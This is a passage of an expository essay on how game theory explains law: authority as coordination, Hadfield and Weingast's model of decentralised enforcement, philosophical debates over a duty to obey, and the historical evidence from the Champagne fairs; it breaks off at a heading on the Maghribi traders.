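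The argument depends on the assumption that people care only about physical outcomes. Mailath and colleagues accept that a law may change people's payoffs by making them feel guilty or afraid of God. Late in his book, Basu also writes of people who "feel pangs of conscience" about breaking the law. Odorović thinks this contradicts Basu's earlier argument.

If we ignore any guilt people feel about breaking it, a law is what game theorists call cheap talk, a message that doesn't change anyone's options or payoffs. Mailath and colleagues define a person as having authority over a set of outcomes if, for each outcome, there is something the person can say that will make everyone act to bring it about, whatever anyone else says. Suppose three friends can eat at a Bulgarian, a Catalan or a Dutch restaurant, and all go wherever the first of them proposes. She has authority over where they meet,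 but not over each friend's movements, because she can't send each friend to a different restaurant. An elderly Mafia don who is too frail to hurt anyone has the same kind of authority, because a subordinate who gets an order expects the other members to kill him if he refuses.

The definition does not determine who will have authority. If the friends care most about eating together, meeting at any of the restaurants is an equilibrium, and any of the three friends could be the one the others follow. A friend can gain authority by having better information, or by refusing to go anywhere but her own choice, which leaves the others little option but to join her. Basu adds that groups may need to settle who has authority in advance. If soldiers under sudden attack must all run to the same hilltop out of ten, they have no time to develop a convention, but they can all follow a commander, whom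 Basu calls a "focal person". The commander has power because each soldier believes the others will listen.

People who hold authority can also lose it. Mailath and colleagues model a court that can announce a speed limit. Prudent drivers will slow down only if they expect at least half of all drivers to do so, and reckless drivers never will. Two thirds of drivers are prudent in good periods, which occur a quarter of the time, and one third are in bad periods. Only the court can tell which kind of period it is. If it announces a limit only in good periods, prudent drivers obey because they know that enough others will. In a bad period, the court may be tempted to announce a limit anyway. The prudent drivers would believe it, and the roads would be safer that day. But those drivers would see most of the traffic speeding past them, and would ignore the court from then on.

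Mailath and colleagues calculate that the court will resist this temptation if its discount factor is at least 2/3. They get this figure by treating a period in which everyone speeds as worth nothing to prudent drivers, although the payoffs in their model make it worth 1. Correcting this lowers the threshold, so 2/3 is still enough. The model fits some familiar behaviour. For example, they suggest that the Supreme Court's fear of losing authority if people ignored its ruling heavily influenced its positions on school desegregation in the 1950s.

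Cheap talk works in these examples because most players want to do what the others are doing. But a customer who stops buying from a dishonest shop goes without the goods, even if every other customer stops too.

### One seller and two buyers

In *What is Law?* (2012), Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, and the political scientist Barry Weingast ask whether self-interested people would take on such costs without a state. In their model, a seller deals with two buyers, A and B, in every period, forever. Each buyer pays a price P in advance for a good worth V, which costs the seller *c* to supply as promised. Sometimes the seller can save *c* by cutting a corner, which leaves one of the buyers with something worthless. This opportunity arises with probability θ for each buyer in each period. The buyers do not care what happens to each other, and nobody can fine the seller.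 A cheated buyer can only respond by refusing to buy for one period.

Let V be 10, P 7, *c* 4, θ 0.2 and the discount factor δ 0.9. A buyer whom the seller cheats at every opportunity receives the good 80 per cent of the time, and so expects 8 − 7 = 1 per period. This is a poor deal, but it is better than nothing, so both buyers keep buying. The seller makes P − *c* = 3 on an honest sale and saves 4 by cheating. If only the victim stays away in the next period, the seller loses 3, which is worth 2.7 today, and cheating pays. If both buyers stay away, the seller loses 5.4 in today's terms, and cheating does not pay. In general, a joint boycott deters the seller when

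*c* < 2δ(P − *c*).

With these numbers, a lone victim could also deter the seller by staying away for two periods, since the seller would lose 5.13. The model excludes this by assumption. Hadfield and Weingast defend their focus on joint action by pointing out that punishers often lose less when they act together, and that one threat can protect both buyers.

The boycott is difficult to organise because buyers disagree about what counts as cheating. Suppose most firms accept deliveries up to four days late, but A has found a way to run its factory without keeping stock, so a late delivery is worthless to it. The seller may have taken A's insistence on punctuality as routine. B can see that the goods arrived four days late but can't tell that this was a serious breach, because only A knows how it judges its contracts. B therefore doesn't know when to join a boycott, and the seller doesn't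 know what to avoid. Announcing afterwards that the seller had cheated would not help A, because the threat of a boycott can't deter a seller who can't predict what will trigger it.

Many models of reputation leave out this problem by assuming that everyone recognises cheating when they see it. Hadfield and Weingast solve it by adding a classification institution, a body or practice that publicly classifies acts as punishable or not. It supplies what they call a "common logic". Village elders, a merchant guild or a supreme court could serve as the institution, R, which has no power to punish. Before delivering, the seller can work out how R would classify its planned action. If a buyer then complains, R announces whether the act was wrongful, and in the next period each buyer decides separately whether to buy. R's rulings will often differ from the private views of buyers A and B, but they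 are common knowledge, so both buyers can act on them and the seller can anticipate the boycott.

### When is it worth joining?

Suppose the seller has wronged B, R has said so, and A is sure that B will boycott. Suppose also that a joint boycott now will deter the seller in every later period from anything R condemns, and that otherwise the seller will go on cheating. Let *r* be the share of acts A considers cheating that R also condemns.

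If A boycotts, it gives up what it would have expected from buying this period, (1 − θ)V − P. In each later period, the seller would have cheated A with probability θ. R's rulings now prevent a share *r* of those losses, each of which would have cost A a good worth V. The gain is therefore *r*θV in every later period, or *r*θVδ/(1 − δ) in today's terms. A does at least as well by joining when

*r*θVδ/(1 − δ) ≥ (1 − θ)V − P,

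which can also be written as

*r* ≥ ((1 − δ)/δ) · ((1 − θ)/θ − P/(θV)).

In the example, joining lowers A's payoff by 1 and raises it by 18*r*, so A joins if *r* is at least 1/18, or about 0.056. A would still support R even if R overlooked seventeen of every eighteen acts that A considers cheating. The threshold is so low because A gets little from an undeterred seller and so loses little by staying away.

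| Change to the example | Lowest *r* at which a buyer joins |
|---|---|
| None | 0.056 |
| Less patience (δ = 0.7) | 0.21 |
| A more valuable good (V = 20) | 0.25 |
| Rarer cheating (θ = 0.05) | 0.56 |
| Rarer still (θ = 0.03) | 1 |

The seller can still be deterred in every row, but only just at δ = 0.7, where cheating saves it 4 and loses it 4.2. As the last two rows show, when cheating is rare, buyers have less to gain from stopping it and more to lose by interrupting a good relationship. If θ is below 0.03, a buyer won't join even if R agrees with it about everything. The model therefore suggests that ordinary people will help to punish common wrongs more readily than rare ones.

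### Why punish a wrong done to somebody else?

The calculation depends on A's boycott deterring future cheating, but it isn't obvious why it would. By the time A has to decide, the seller has already cheated B, and A can't undo that. If everyone were certain that A would join the next boycott whatever it did now, A could skip this one and keep the 1. B could reason the same way, so the threat of a boycott would not be credible.

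The usual remedy in repeated games, which Fudenberg and Maskin use in their proof, is to punish players who fail to punish. Here, the seller would have to help punish a buyer who broke the boycott. But because the price is fixed, the seller gains nothing from a system that stops it from cheating, and has no reason to help maintain the system.

Hadfield and Weingast argue that buyers have an incentive to join a boycott because their views of R are private. Only A knows how well R's rulings match its own judgment, and A may have decided after new rulings that R is no longer worth supporting. The others therefore think there is some chance, ρ, that A has given up on R. If A joins the boycott, they continue to believe that it probably supports R, but if A buys as usual, they conclude that it doesn't. B then has no reason to boycott in future, and the seller can cheat them both. So A punishes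 a wrong done to B to show that it still supports an arrangement that also protects A. The argument only works if the others are at least slightly unsure about A, since otherwise they would learn nothing from its boycott.

However, the arrangement fails if the buyers doubt each other too much. If A thinks B will join with probability 1 − ρ, A expects only that fraction of the gain, and the threshold for *r* becomes 0.056/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.2 the threshold is 0.069, so this much doubt hardly affects the buyers.

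The seller is much more sensitive to doubt, because the probability that both buyers stay away is only (1 − ρ)², or 0.64. A seller who considers only joint boycotts expects to lose about 3.5 by cheating, less than the 4 it saves, so it cheats. A seller who also counts the sale it would lose to a lone boycotter expects to lose 4.3 and behaves honestly, but it too will cheat once ρ exceeds about 0.26. Both calculations leave out what the seller would gain in later periods if the boycott failed and nobody threatened another, so even less doubt may be enough to make it cheat. With these numbers, the seller's doubt about the buyers' resolve would end the arrangement well before the buyers lost interest in boycotting.

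### What kind of institution can do this?

Buyers would not give up a period's trade just because an official announced that someone had done wrong. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) work out what R must be like by following a buyer's reasoning about whether to boycott.

The buyer gives something up now in return for protection over many later periods, so R's rulings need to be stable. If they changed sharply from year to year, the buyer could not judge from today's rulings how well R would protect it later. For the same reason, R should not condemn acts retroactively or announce one rule and apply another.

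R also needs to be general. Nobody can list in advance every way a delivery might go wrong, least of all for a firm trying something new. The buyer must therefore be able to infer from R's principles or its other rulings what it would decide in a case that has never come up.

Some cases will depend on facts that only the buyer knows, such as A's lack of stock. For the buyer to count on R to take those facts into account, R has to be open, which means that the buyer can present evidence and arguments and everyone can see the reasons for the decision.

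Finally, R's reasoning needs to be impersonal. If the answer depended on who was deciding, the buyer would have to predict that person's interests as well as the rules. For the same reason, A can't offer its own private judgment as the common standard. And since R's principles will sometimes conflict or leave gaps, some recognised authority must make the final decision. A must predict R's rulings correctly, expect B and the seller to make the same prediction, and expect them to expect A to make it. The system can therefore tolerate much less ambiguity than any one buyer could.

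These features closely resemble those that the legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought rules must have to count as law, including generality, stability, clarity and publicity. Fuller and others often defended them as fair, or as necessary for people to guide their conduct by rules. Hadfield and Weingast derive much the same list from the motives of buyers who care only about their own purchases.

But such buyers do not produce equality, because R has to offer something only to those whose help it needs. If a third buyer, C, would add nothing to a boycott, R can ignore wrongs against C altogether. Hadfield and Weingast give the example of an elite whose members protect one another and leave the peasants unprotected. Even the buyers R needs may get very little from it. In the numerical example, they will support an institution that overlooks most of the wrongs against them, because the model includes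 no rival institution and their only alternative to R is no deterrence at all.

The list of features also has weaker support than the equilibrium. The 2012 proof assumes that R gives clear, public and unique answers, and shows that this is sufficient for joint punishment, but not that a vaguer institution would fail. A group of three also does not need impersonal reasoning, since the buyers and the seller could ask one trusted person about every delivery. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge this, but argue that one person could not answer everyone's questions in a large market. This is plausible, but they did not prove it. The 2014 article nevertheless treats the features as necessary.

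### What the model leaves unexplained

The International Center for Law & Economics commentary *What is Law?* describes the 2012 article as an existence proof rather than an empirical prediction. The model shows that self-interested people could sustain law without a state, but not that they will, because nobody ever boycotting is also an equilibrium.

In the model, every buyer is also indispensable to deterrence. In a large group, a buyer might reasonably hope that enough others will punish without it. Suppose A thinks its absence has only a one in twenty chance of ending deterrence. Joining still costs 1, but the expected gain falls from 18*r* to 0.9*r*, so A will stay out even if R agrees with it about everything. Hadfield and Weingast recognise this free-rider problem, but reply that in their model a buyer who stays out still loses something, because the others become less confident that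 the system will last. They expect, but have not proved, that the equilibrium will survive where only a few people can punish any given wrong, so that each person's choice is noticeable.

Explaining where R comes from is harder. R can coordinate A and B only if each expects the other to consult R rather than a rival body. Forming those expectations is itself a coordination problem, which the model assumes A and B have already solved. In their 2014 article, Hadfield and Weingast say they do not yet know how to build legal order where none exists. They suspect that foreign aid for legal reform has often failed because it set up courts and codes without changing what people expected of one another.

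The people who run R have motives too, so Basu's question about the officer also applies to them. Buyers need them to be neutral, but the model gives them no payoffs and so no reason to be. The court described by Mailath and colleagues suggests part of an answer, since it avoids unwise orders to preserve its authority. But Mailath and colleagues assume that the court wants what is best for prudent drivers. Hadfield and Weingast similarly suggest that an institution with no force of its own has to stay credible, because it achieves nothing unless ordinary people choose to act on its rulings.

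If so, a government that can punish without ordinary people's help may have less reason to keep its law general, open and impersonal. Hadfield and Weingast conjecture that no legal order can rest on state force alone, because the state would have to pay people to enforce its rules and then pay others to watch them, at a cost that rises with each layer of oversight. Basu's game does not support this conjecture, because its officer and citizens could reach the same equilibrium under a dictator.

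## If law coordinates people, do they have a duty to obey it?

Coordination alone probably doesn't create a duty to obey the law. If everyone else keeps left, a driver has a reason to keep left too, but she would have the same reason if the custom had grown up without a law. A dictator can also coordinate people, and hardly anyone thinks his subjects owe him obedience. Philosophers who believe in a duty to obey have therefore had to add another argument, usually one based on fairness or on the superior judgement of whoever makes the rules.

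Joseph Raz and John Finnis, two legal philosophers at Oxford, debated whether people have a duty to obey laws that coordinate them, using the example of a law against polluting rivers. Suppose ten farms share a river. Each farm's waste costs it 2 a year to treat, and a clean river is worth 5 a year to each farm.

### Is the foundation of law a convention?

The farmers need to know whether a ban on discharging waste is law before they can ask whether to obey it. Suppose an elected assembly bans discharges and the provincial governor issues a decree allowing them. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart argued that a legal system rests on a rule of recognition, a practice shared by judges and other officials that settles what counts as law. In this province, the rule might be that the assembly's statutes override any decree. No statute could make that rule valid, because the statute's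 own validity would depend on it. According to Hart, the rule exists because officials follow it and criticise colleagues who don't.

In *Coordination and Convention at the Foundations of Law*, Postema (1982) interpreted this practice as a convention in Lewis's sense. An inspector who enforces the assembly's ban achieves little if the judge then applies the governor's decree, and farmers deciding whether to buy treatment tanks need to know which of the two both officials will follow. Each official therefore has a reason to use the same source of law as the others. If this is right, the rule of recognition can be merely a fact about what officials do and still give them a reason to follow it.

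But judges don't seem to treat their constitution as a convention, the way drivers treat keeping to the left. If it were a convention by Lewis's definition, they would be willing to follow a different source of law if everyone else did. A judge who thinks only an elected assembly has the right to make law might keep applying the ban after all her colleagues have started following the governor. If she would rather resign than apply the decree, she isn't playing a coordination game.

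*On convention* (Marmor, 1996) makes a more basic objection to Lewis. Some conventions solve a problem that people already had and that can be described without mentioning the convention. Others create the activity that gives people their aims, as chess created the aim of checkmating a king. Marmor later argued that rules of recognition are conventions of this second kind. The comparison with chess has some force, because judges have no need to match each other's rulings until some rule has made them judges. Game theory can then explain why they keep to a common source of law, but not how they came to have the aims that the explanation assumes.

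Scott Shapiro's *Legality* (2011) bases legal rules on plans rather than conventions, specifically the plans of officials who intend to regulate behaviour. Plans commit the people who adopt them, as a traveller's plan to leave at noon commits her to packing in the morning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) explains that critics like Shapiro think Hart made a category mistake when he tried to reduce rules, which people can follow or break, to practices, which are things people do.

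In *Homo Ludicus*, Sardo and Esposito reply on behalf of the game theorists. Shapiro relies on Michael Bratman's account of shared intention, in which each person intends that the group act, partly because the others intend it too, and all of this is common knowledge. Sardo and Esposito find it hardly plausible that a whole community shares a plan in this sense. They think people only need reasonable expectations about each other's strategies. If a driver runs a red light, others can complain that she was expected to play a game whose solution requires her to stop.

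However, the word "expected" is ambiguous. Suppose the farms downstream know that the top farm empties its tanks into the river every Saturday night. They expect this in the sense that they predict it, but they still have a complaint. Predictions explain how people can rely on one another, but not why people regard a breach of a rule as wrong even when it surprises nobody. Green (1999), in *Positivism and Conventionalism*, concludes that any plausible theory of law probably needs an account of social norms, and that a fully satisfactory account has proved surprisingly hard to find.

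### Does the power to coordinate give law authority?

Here, someone has authority if they can give others a duty to do something by telling them to do it. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), wrote that obeying a person means doing what he says "because he tells you to do it". By this definition, a farmer who treats her waste because she likes clean water isn't obeying anyone.

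Raz denied that people have a general duty to obey the law, even in a just society. He agreed that everyone has a moral reason to help keep rivers clean if enough others do, and that a law can help by announcing what each person should contribute. But he thought this reason came entirely from the practice of cooperation. If nine farms already treat their waste, the tenth has the same reason to join them whether a statute, a campaign or a habit got the others started.

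In *The Authority of Law in the Predicament of Contemporary Social Theory*, Finnis (1985) replied that Raz had wrongly assumed people agree about the river. Some want pure water, some want to use the river as a free sewer, some would let farms discharge as much as they like for a fee, and some would allow limited discharges under supervision. If a quarter of the population acts on each view, nobody gets clean water. People who disagree like this can act together only if they accept somebody's authority to choose a policy.

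Finnis imagines a farmer who thinks that a ban on pollution is bad for the country and for his farm. Neither campaigners nor his neighbours' growing habit of avoiding pollution gives him sufficient reason to comply. He has a reason once the ban is law, because the same legal system stops people from burning down his barns, makes his customers pay and supports his prices, partly through laws that other people dislike. When his side wins a vote, he expects the losers to comply. Finnis describes the law as a "seamless web" from which people may not pick the parts that suit them. He adds that law stands out as the place to look for a solution to any coordination problem, and that its stable, general and impartial procedures give people grounds for treating it that way.

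Green (1983), in *Law, Co-ordination, and the Common Good*, had already objected to this kind of argument. He argued that self-interest is enough to make people coordinate when doing so is in each person's interest, and that when it isn't, the fact that a law would coordinate them gives them no duty to obey it. The river example illustrates both cases. The table gives one farm's payoff when the other nine treat their waste.

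| | It treats its waste | It discharges |
|---|---|---|
| **The river needs all ten farms to treat** | 3 | 0 |
| **Any nine farms are enough** | 3 | 5 |
| **The river needs all ten, but clean water is worth only 1 to this farm** | −1 | 0 |

If the river stays clean only when all ten farms treat their waste, an ordinary farm gains by treating its own, and a duty would add nothing to that incentive. If nine farms are enough, it gains 2 by leaving the work to the others. A farm that hardly values clean water, like the one Finnis imagines, would rather have no scheme. Farms in these last two positions need either a penalty or a moral argument beyond the need to coordinate to give them a reason to comply.

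Finnis accepts this about coordination problems as game theorists define them, and says that deviating in such a problem would be irrational rather than wrong. But he considers Green's criticism irrelevant because he uses the term more broadly, for any situation in which many people could gain from acting together, enough of them want some such arrangement, and they need to select one and keep to it. The broader definition does escape the objection, but the duty then rests on fairness. Coordination explains why the farms need a single scheme, but the farmer has a duty to follow it because it would be unfair to take the benefits of the legal system and refuse the burdens.

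Finnis exaggerates when he says that game theory can't represent this motive because its players only maximise their own payoffs. Payoffs can measure anything a player cares about. If a dislike of acting unfairly lowers the free rider's payoff from discharging from 5 to 2, it will treat its waste. This calculation predicts what a fair-minded farmer will do, but it doesn't show that the other farmers ought to be fair-minded.

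Fairness also has problems as a basis for obedience. Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who take turns entertaining the whole street over a loudspeaker. A person who has enjoyed listening does not seem to owe them a day at the microphone. Defenders of the fairness argument answer that a legal order, unlike entertainment, supplies security, which nobody can live well without. Yet someone who sincerely rejects a benefit, even a valuable one, isn't obviously taking advantage of those who provide it. A fair share may also differ from what the law demands. If the assembly makes small farms pay for the waste of large ones, fairness may require less of the small farms than the statute does. The argument is weaker still for people the law leaves out, such as the peasants in Hadfield and Weingast's example.

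### Authority as a service

Raz thought authority was possible. In *The Problem of Authority*, he described the problem as one of justifying "subjecting one's will to that of another". His solution, which he called the service conception of authority, was that a person has authority over someone else if she would act better on the reasons she already has by accepting that person's directives than by working everything out herself.

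Suppose a river agency with long records of the water's flow limits how much nitrogen each farm may discharge. A farmer already has reasons to protect the river and to avoid needless expense. The agency has weighed these reasons and knows more than she does about what the river can absorb. If she treats the limit as one more consideration and weighs everything again, she loses the benefit of the agency's knowledge. The limit should therefore replace her own judgement about how much to discharge. Raz calls a directive that works this way a pre-emptive reason.

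Coordination matters here because officials may be better than individual farmers at judging when a common scheme is worth having. Raz thought the ability to secure coordination was a major factor, perhaps the main one, in the legitimacy of political authorities. But this kind of authority is piecemeal, so its extent can vary from person to person. A farmer who is also a hydrologist may have less reason to defer to the agency's science. But if the other farms will follow only the agency's limit, she may still do better by following it than by following her own more accurate one.

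Green doubts that coordination needs much authority. The agency could publish its measurements, or charge for each kilogram of nitrogen, and let the farmers decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites Green and Raz for the point that contributing to a valuable collective effort seems to be an ordinary reason, which people weigh against others. If so, the value of coordination does not by itself make the agency's limit pre-emptive.

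Stephen Darwall objects that Raz's test does not distinguish an authority from a good adviser. A client may get richer by following her financial adviser's instructions than by making her own choices, but the adviser has no standing to demand that she follow them. Raz replied that someone can have the power to impose duties without having a right to obedience. He could also say that people are free not to pursue wealth, or that it is sometimes more important to decide for oneself than to decide well.

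Thomas Christiano gives a case that is harder to answer. George opposes the Nazis but accepts a job running their chemical weapons factory, because he knows he would run it worse than anyone else they might hire. He can best slow production by following their orders incompetently, so Raz's test seems to give the Nazis authority over him. A more natural conclusion is that the test omits a condition, perhaps that the authority must belong to a minimally just system. That condition, like Finnis's fairness, has nothing to do with how well the orders coordinate people.

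### Does self-interest explain following a rule?

The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin held that having a legal duty means being liable to some harm for disobeying a sovereign's command. Hart objected that judges would not regard a farm that discharges its waste every year and pays the fine as having bought a licence to pollute. He also pointed out that people speak of duties where there is no penalty, such as the highest court's duty to apply the law. A gunman can leave a victim with no sensible choice but to hand over money without giving the victim an obligation to do so.

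Hart also described an observer who knows only that cars usually stop when a traffic light turns red. To the observer, the light is a sign that cars will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain. Drivers treat the light as a reason to stop, and the rule about stopping as a standard for criticising people who don't. Hart called this attitude the internal point of view. In his theory, officials must have this attitude towards the rule of recognition, while ordinary citizens may obey the law only from fear.

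Game theory can explain much of why people obey the law even when they don't fear punishment. In a correlated equilibrium, a driver has a reason to stop at a red light because the signal leads the other drivers to go. The highest court may apply the law because it would otherwise lose its authority, like the court that Mailath and colleagues describe. Hart allowed that people may accept a rule out of long-term self-interest. But the equilibrium gives a driver no reason to wait at a red light when the crossroads is empty, even though she still breaks a rule by driving on from Hart's internal point of view, which treats the rule as a standard for conduct.

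Chapman (2004), in *Private Rationality and Public Reasonableness*, thinks the difficulty comes from how players in game theory reason. In one of his games, two friends who can't communicate each choose between two restaurants. They get 4 each if they meet at Andy's, 2 each if they meet at Bob's, and nothing if they miss each other. A player who asks "What should I do, given what my friend will do?" gets no answer, even though Andy's seems the obvious choice, because her friend is asking the same question. Chapman's players instead ask "What should we do?", each conclude that they should meet at Andy's, and do their part by going there. He sees this kind of reasoning in contract law. When a buyer meant old oats and a seller meant new ones, the court asks what their agreement would reasonably have meant in public, rather than looking for an overlap in their private thoughts.

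On the river, only nine of the ten farms need to treat their waste. The farmers can all share the plan "we should all treat our waste", but not "everyone should treat their waste except me", because each farmer would mean a different exception. They can also share the plan of doing whatever makes the ten farms best off in total, which lets one farm discharge and raises the total from 30 to 32. Chapman acknowledges that people may have several shared plans to choose from, though he expects this to cause fewer problems than choosing among actions directly. A game theorist can reply that choosing a plan is itself a coordination problem, and that a statute solves it by making one plan stand out, as McAdams argues.

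Chapman's evidence comes from an experiment in which Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had people play prisoner's dilemmas. Players cooperated 3 per cent of the time when they knew that the other player had defected, 16 per cent when they knew that the other had cooperated, and 37 per cent when they didn't know. This pattern is difficult to explain as a calculation of payoffs. Someone who would defect in both of the known cases should also defect without knowing which is true, so at most 19 per cent should cooperate then, even if the 3 per cent and the 16 per cent were entirely different people. Shafir and Tversky suggested that uncertainty made people think of the outcome as something the two players would determine together. The result is good evidence that people don't always reason strategically, but weaker evidence for Chapman's alternative, because most players still defected and some of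 those who cooperated may have felt that doing so would somehow make the other player cooperate too.

### How much depends on coercion?

Frederick Schauer argues in *The Force of Law* (2015) that philosophers have neglected coercion because they can imagine law without it. Raz, for example, had described a society of angels who would need laws to coordinate but never punishment. Schauer thinks coercion can be central to understanding law even if it isn't essential, much as flight matters to understanding birds although penguins can't fly. He also distinguishes doing what the law requires from doing it because the law requires it. Most people would refrain from murder anyway, so a better test is whether people obey a law when they dislike it or would gain by breaking it, and have no penalty to fear. Schauer doubts that many do.

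By this test, we can learn nothing about obedience from the farm that gains from treating its waste. We would have to see what the free rider and the reluctant farmer do when no inspector is on duty.

Green (2016), in *The forces of law*, answers that law's force consists of imposing duties, using coercion and exercising social power, and that Schauer wrongly reduces these three things to one. Rasmusen, an economist, agrees with Schauer that coercion seems to dominate, but thinks a considerable part of law serves other purposes, including coordination. On Basu's argument, coercion can't be the whole explanation, since inspectors also need a reason to collect fines. A fine can also affect people who would never have to pay it. When the river needs all ten farms to treat their waste, a farm that does so while another discharges ends up with −2. A willing farmer may therefore want a fine mainly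 as an assurance that her neighbours will treat their waste too.

### When compliance stops paying

Suppose the river stays clean if nine farms treat their waste, the fine for discharging is 30, and inspectors catch one offender in ten. The average penalty is then 3, while treatment costs 2. One farmer treats his waste because it is cheaper than risking the fine, and his neighbour treats hers because the law requires it. An observer couldn't tell their motives from their behaviour. If budget cuts then reduce the chance of detection to one in twenty, the average penalty falls to 1.5, and the first farmer starts discharging while his neighbour keeps treating her waste.

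A game theorist could model the neighbour as feeling guilt that subtracts 3 from her payoff whenever she discharges. But if the cost of treatment rose to 5, the guilt and the average penalty would total only 4.5, and the model would predict that she discharges. Raz's rule-follower would still comply, because she takes the ban to exclude ordinary reasons of cost and convenience from consideration. The ban need not exclude every reason, so she might still open the valve if a tank was about to burst over a worker. The modeller could raise the guilt to whatever figure fits her behaviour, but only after observing it. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can rationally ignore a valid reason in this way, and treat a legal duty as a presumption that sufficiently strong reasons can defeat.

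Farmers like her need fewer inspectors, and they keep to a scheme even in years when it doesn't benefit them, but they could also be dangerous. If the governor ordered the farms to cut off a village's water, her neighbour would ask what he stood to gain or lose. On Raz's account, she should ask whether following the order would help her act on the reasons she really has, and refuse if it would not. If she treated every legal order as binding without asking that, she would be easier for a bad government to rule than her neighbour, whom it would have to bribe or frighten.

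## Does the historical record fit the theory?

The historical record partly fits the theory. Medieval merchants, Californian ranchers and the citizens of classical Athens all kept order with much less help from officials than a modern state provides, so decentralised enforcement is possible. But they all had public institutions nearby, and historians disagree about how much those institutions contributed to keeping order. They disagree most sharply about the fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France, where Flemish and Italian merchants met in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries to trade cloth for spices and arrange loans.

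### A judge who cannot make anyone pay

A merchant who sold bad cloth at a fair could leave for home before the buyer noticed. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled how merchants might have trusted each other anyway. Each pair of traders plays a prisoner's dilemma. Honest trade earns each trader 1, and mutual cheating, which also represents not trading, earns each 0. Suppose a trader who cheats an honest partner gets 3 and the victim loses 2.

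In a large market, the main obstacle to honest trade is a lack of information. Traders who seldom meet the same person twice can still keep each other honest if everyone knows how everyone else has behaved. A trader in good standing cheats any partner who broke the rules last time and deals honestly with the rest. With these payoffs, nobody gains by deviating if the discount factor δ is at least two thirds. But if traders know nothing about their partners' pasts and never meet the same partner again, the only equilibrium is for everyone to cheat.

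In the model, a judge supplies information about traders' past conduct. Before trading, each trader can pay the judge a fee to learn whether the partner has an unpaid judgment. If the partner then cheats, a trader who paid the fee can complain, at a further cost. The model at first assumes that the judge is honest and never wrong. He orders the cheat to pay damages but cannot collect them. He can only record that the cheat has not paid and tell anyone who asks. Traders refuse to deal with anyone who has an unpaid judgment.

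Let the fee be 0.2, the cost of complaining 1 and the discount factor δ 0.9. Damages are 2, but paying them costs the cheat 4 because half the value is lost in the transfer. Honest trade is worth 0.8 a period after the fee, so a trader's future in the market has a present value of 7.2.

| Decision | Payoff from following the rules | Payoff from breaking them |
|---|---|---|
| A cheat decides whether to pay damages | −4 + 7.2 = 3.2 | 0 |
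| A victim decides whether to complain | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 |
| A trader decides whether to deal honestly | 1 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| A trader decides whether to pay the fee | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0 |

The damages have to be large enough to deter cheating and to make complaining worthwhile, but not so large that a cheat would rather leave for good. If α is the payoff from cheating an honest partner, Q the fee, C the cost of complaining and *f*(*x*) what it costs a trader to hand over *x*, then damages of J work when

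(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ *f*(J) ≥ max[α − 1, *f*(C)].

In the example, *f*(J) can be anything from 2 to 7.2. The system can work under much worse conditions. Milgrom and colleagues give a case in which cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade, the fee takes a third of the profit, and a complaint costs three times the profit. The system still works in that case if δ is at least 0.9.

Hadfield and Weingast's buyers had to give up a worthwhile purchase to join a boycott. In this model, traders lose nothing by boycotting someone with an unpaid judgment, because that person would cheat them anyway. It is harder to get traders to pay a fee for information that mostly protects other people, so the judge refuses to hear complaints from anyone who has not paid it. Since nobody cheats in equilibrium, the fee is the only cost traders bear.

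Milgrom and colleagues also treat the judge as self-interested. Suppose he threatens to report a false judgment against an honest trader who won't pay a bribe. The trader expects that if he pays once, he will face the same demand in every later period, which would leave him nothing. His best option after paying would be to cheat his partner and disappear, which brings at most 2.8. If he refuses, he misses one period's trade but keeps a future worth 7.2, so he refuses and the judge loses a fee. A trader who really has an unpaid judgment is a greater danger, because he could cheat his next partner and share the 2.8 with a judge who kept quiet. Milgrom and colleagues call this the most difficult kind of bribery to deter, and do not solve it.

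### The count's courts

Merchants at the real fairs did not have to query a judge before each deal. Milgrom and colleagues argue that control over entry served the same purpose, since a merchant who had not paid a judgment could not get in. They add that anyone caught cheating at the fair was imprisoned, which is more force than the judge in their model can use.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found no private judges at the fairs. The fair-wardens who heard disputes were officials of the count of Champagne. They first appear in the records in 1174, ran a court throughout each fair by the 1220s at the latest, and by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants could also use the count's ordinary courts, town courts or church courts. At one of the fairs in Provins, a priory's court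 was so popular that it customarily sat until midnight on the last day of its jurisdiction. Edwards and Ogilvie think competition among the courts encouraged fair judgments. They found no evidence that any of these courts applied a legal code made by merchants. Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* also notes that some research casts doubt on whether the "law merchant" ever existed as a legal code.

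The fairs prospered under the counts and collapsed after the French crown took over Champagne in 1285. Taxes from five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9 and 1,760 by about 1310. In January 1297, royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at one fair and sold their goods. Edwards and Ogilvie conclude that the fairs' success depended on public authorities. The collapse is good evidence that a ruler can ruin a market by robbing the merchants who trade there, but weaker evidence that merchants needed a ruler's courts to enforce their contracts with each other, since a private judge could not have stopped the king's officials either.

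The courts themselves are better evidence, because they had coercive powers and merchants chose to use them. But those powers mostly ended at the border of Champagne. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that merchants who had gone home still paid their debts because a defaulter would have had to stay away from Champagne permanently and lose profitable trade that he could not find elsewhere. This is the calculation in the first row of the table above, except that the count's officers kept the defaulter away, so other merchants did not have to investigate him or refuse his business.

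After about 1260, the wardens also pressured foreign courts. If a debtor had left, they wrote to the authorities where he was, and after at least three letters they could threaten to ban all merchants under that jurisdiction. When the mayor of London decided that a Florentine merchant owed nothing, the wardens threatened to ban the merchants of London, not those of Florence. These threats gave foreign officials their own reason to enforce debts, but often not a strong enough one. London officials put the wardens off for seven years, and Florentine officials once replied that they were too busy.

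Champagne is therefore a poor example of private enforcement, though it still illustrates fairly well how the fear of losing future trade can work alongside public courts. Milgrom and colleagues thought states eventually replaced private judges because a ruler who can seize property spares every trader the cost of making inquiries. Edwards and Ogilvie's evidence indicates that the counts already provided this service when the fairs were at their height.

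### The Maghribi traders

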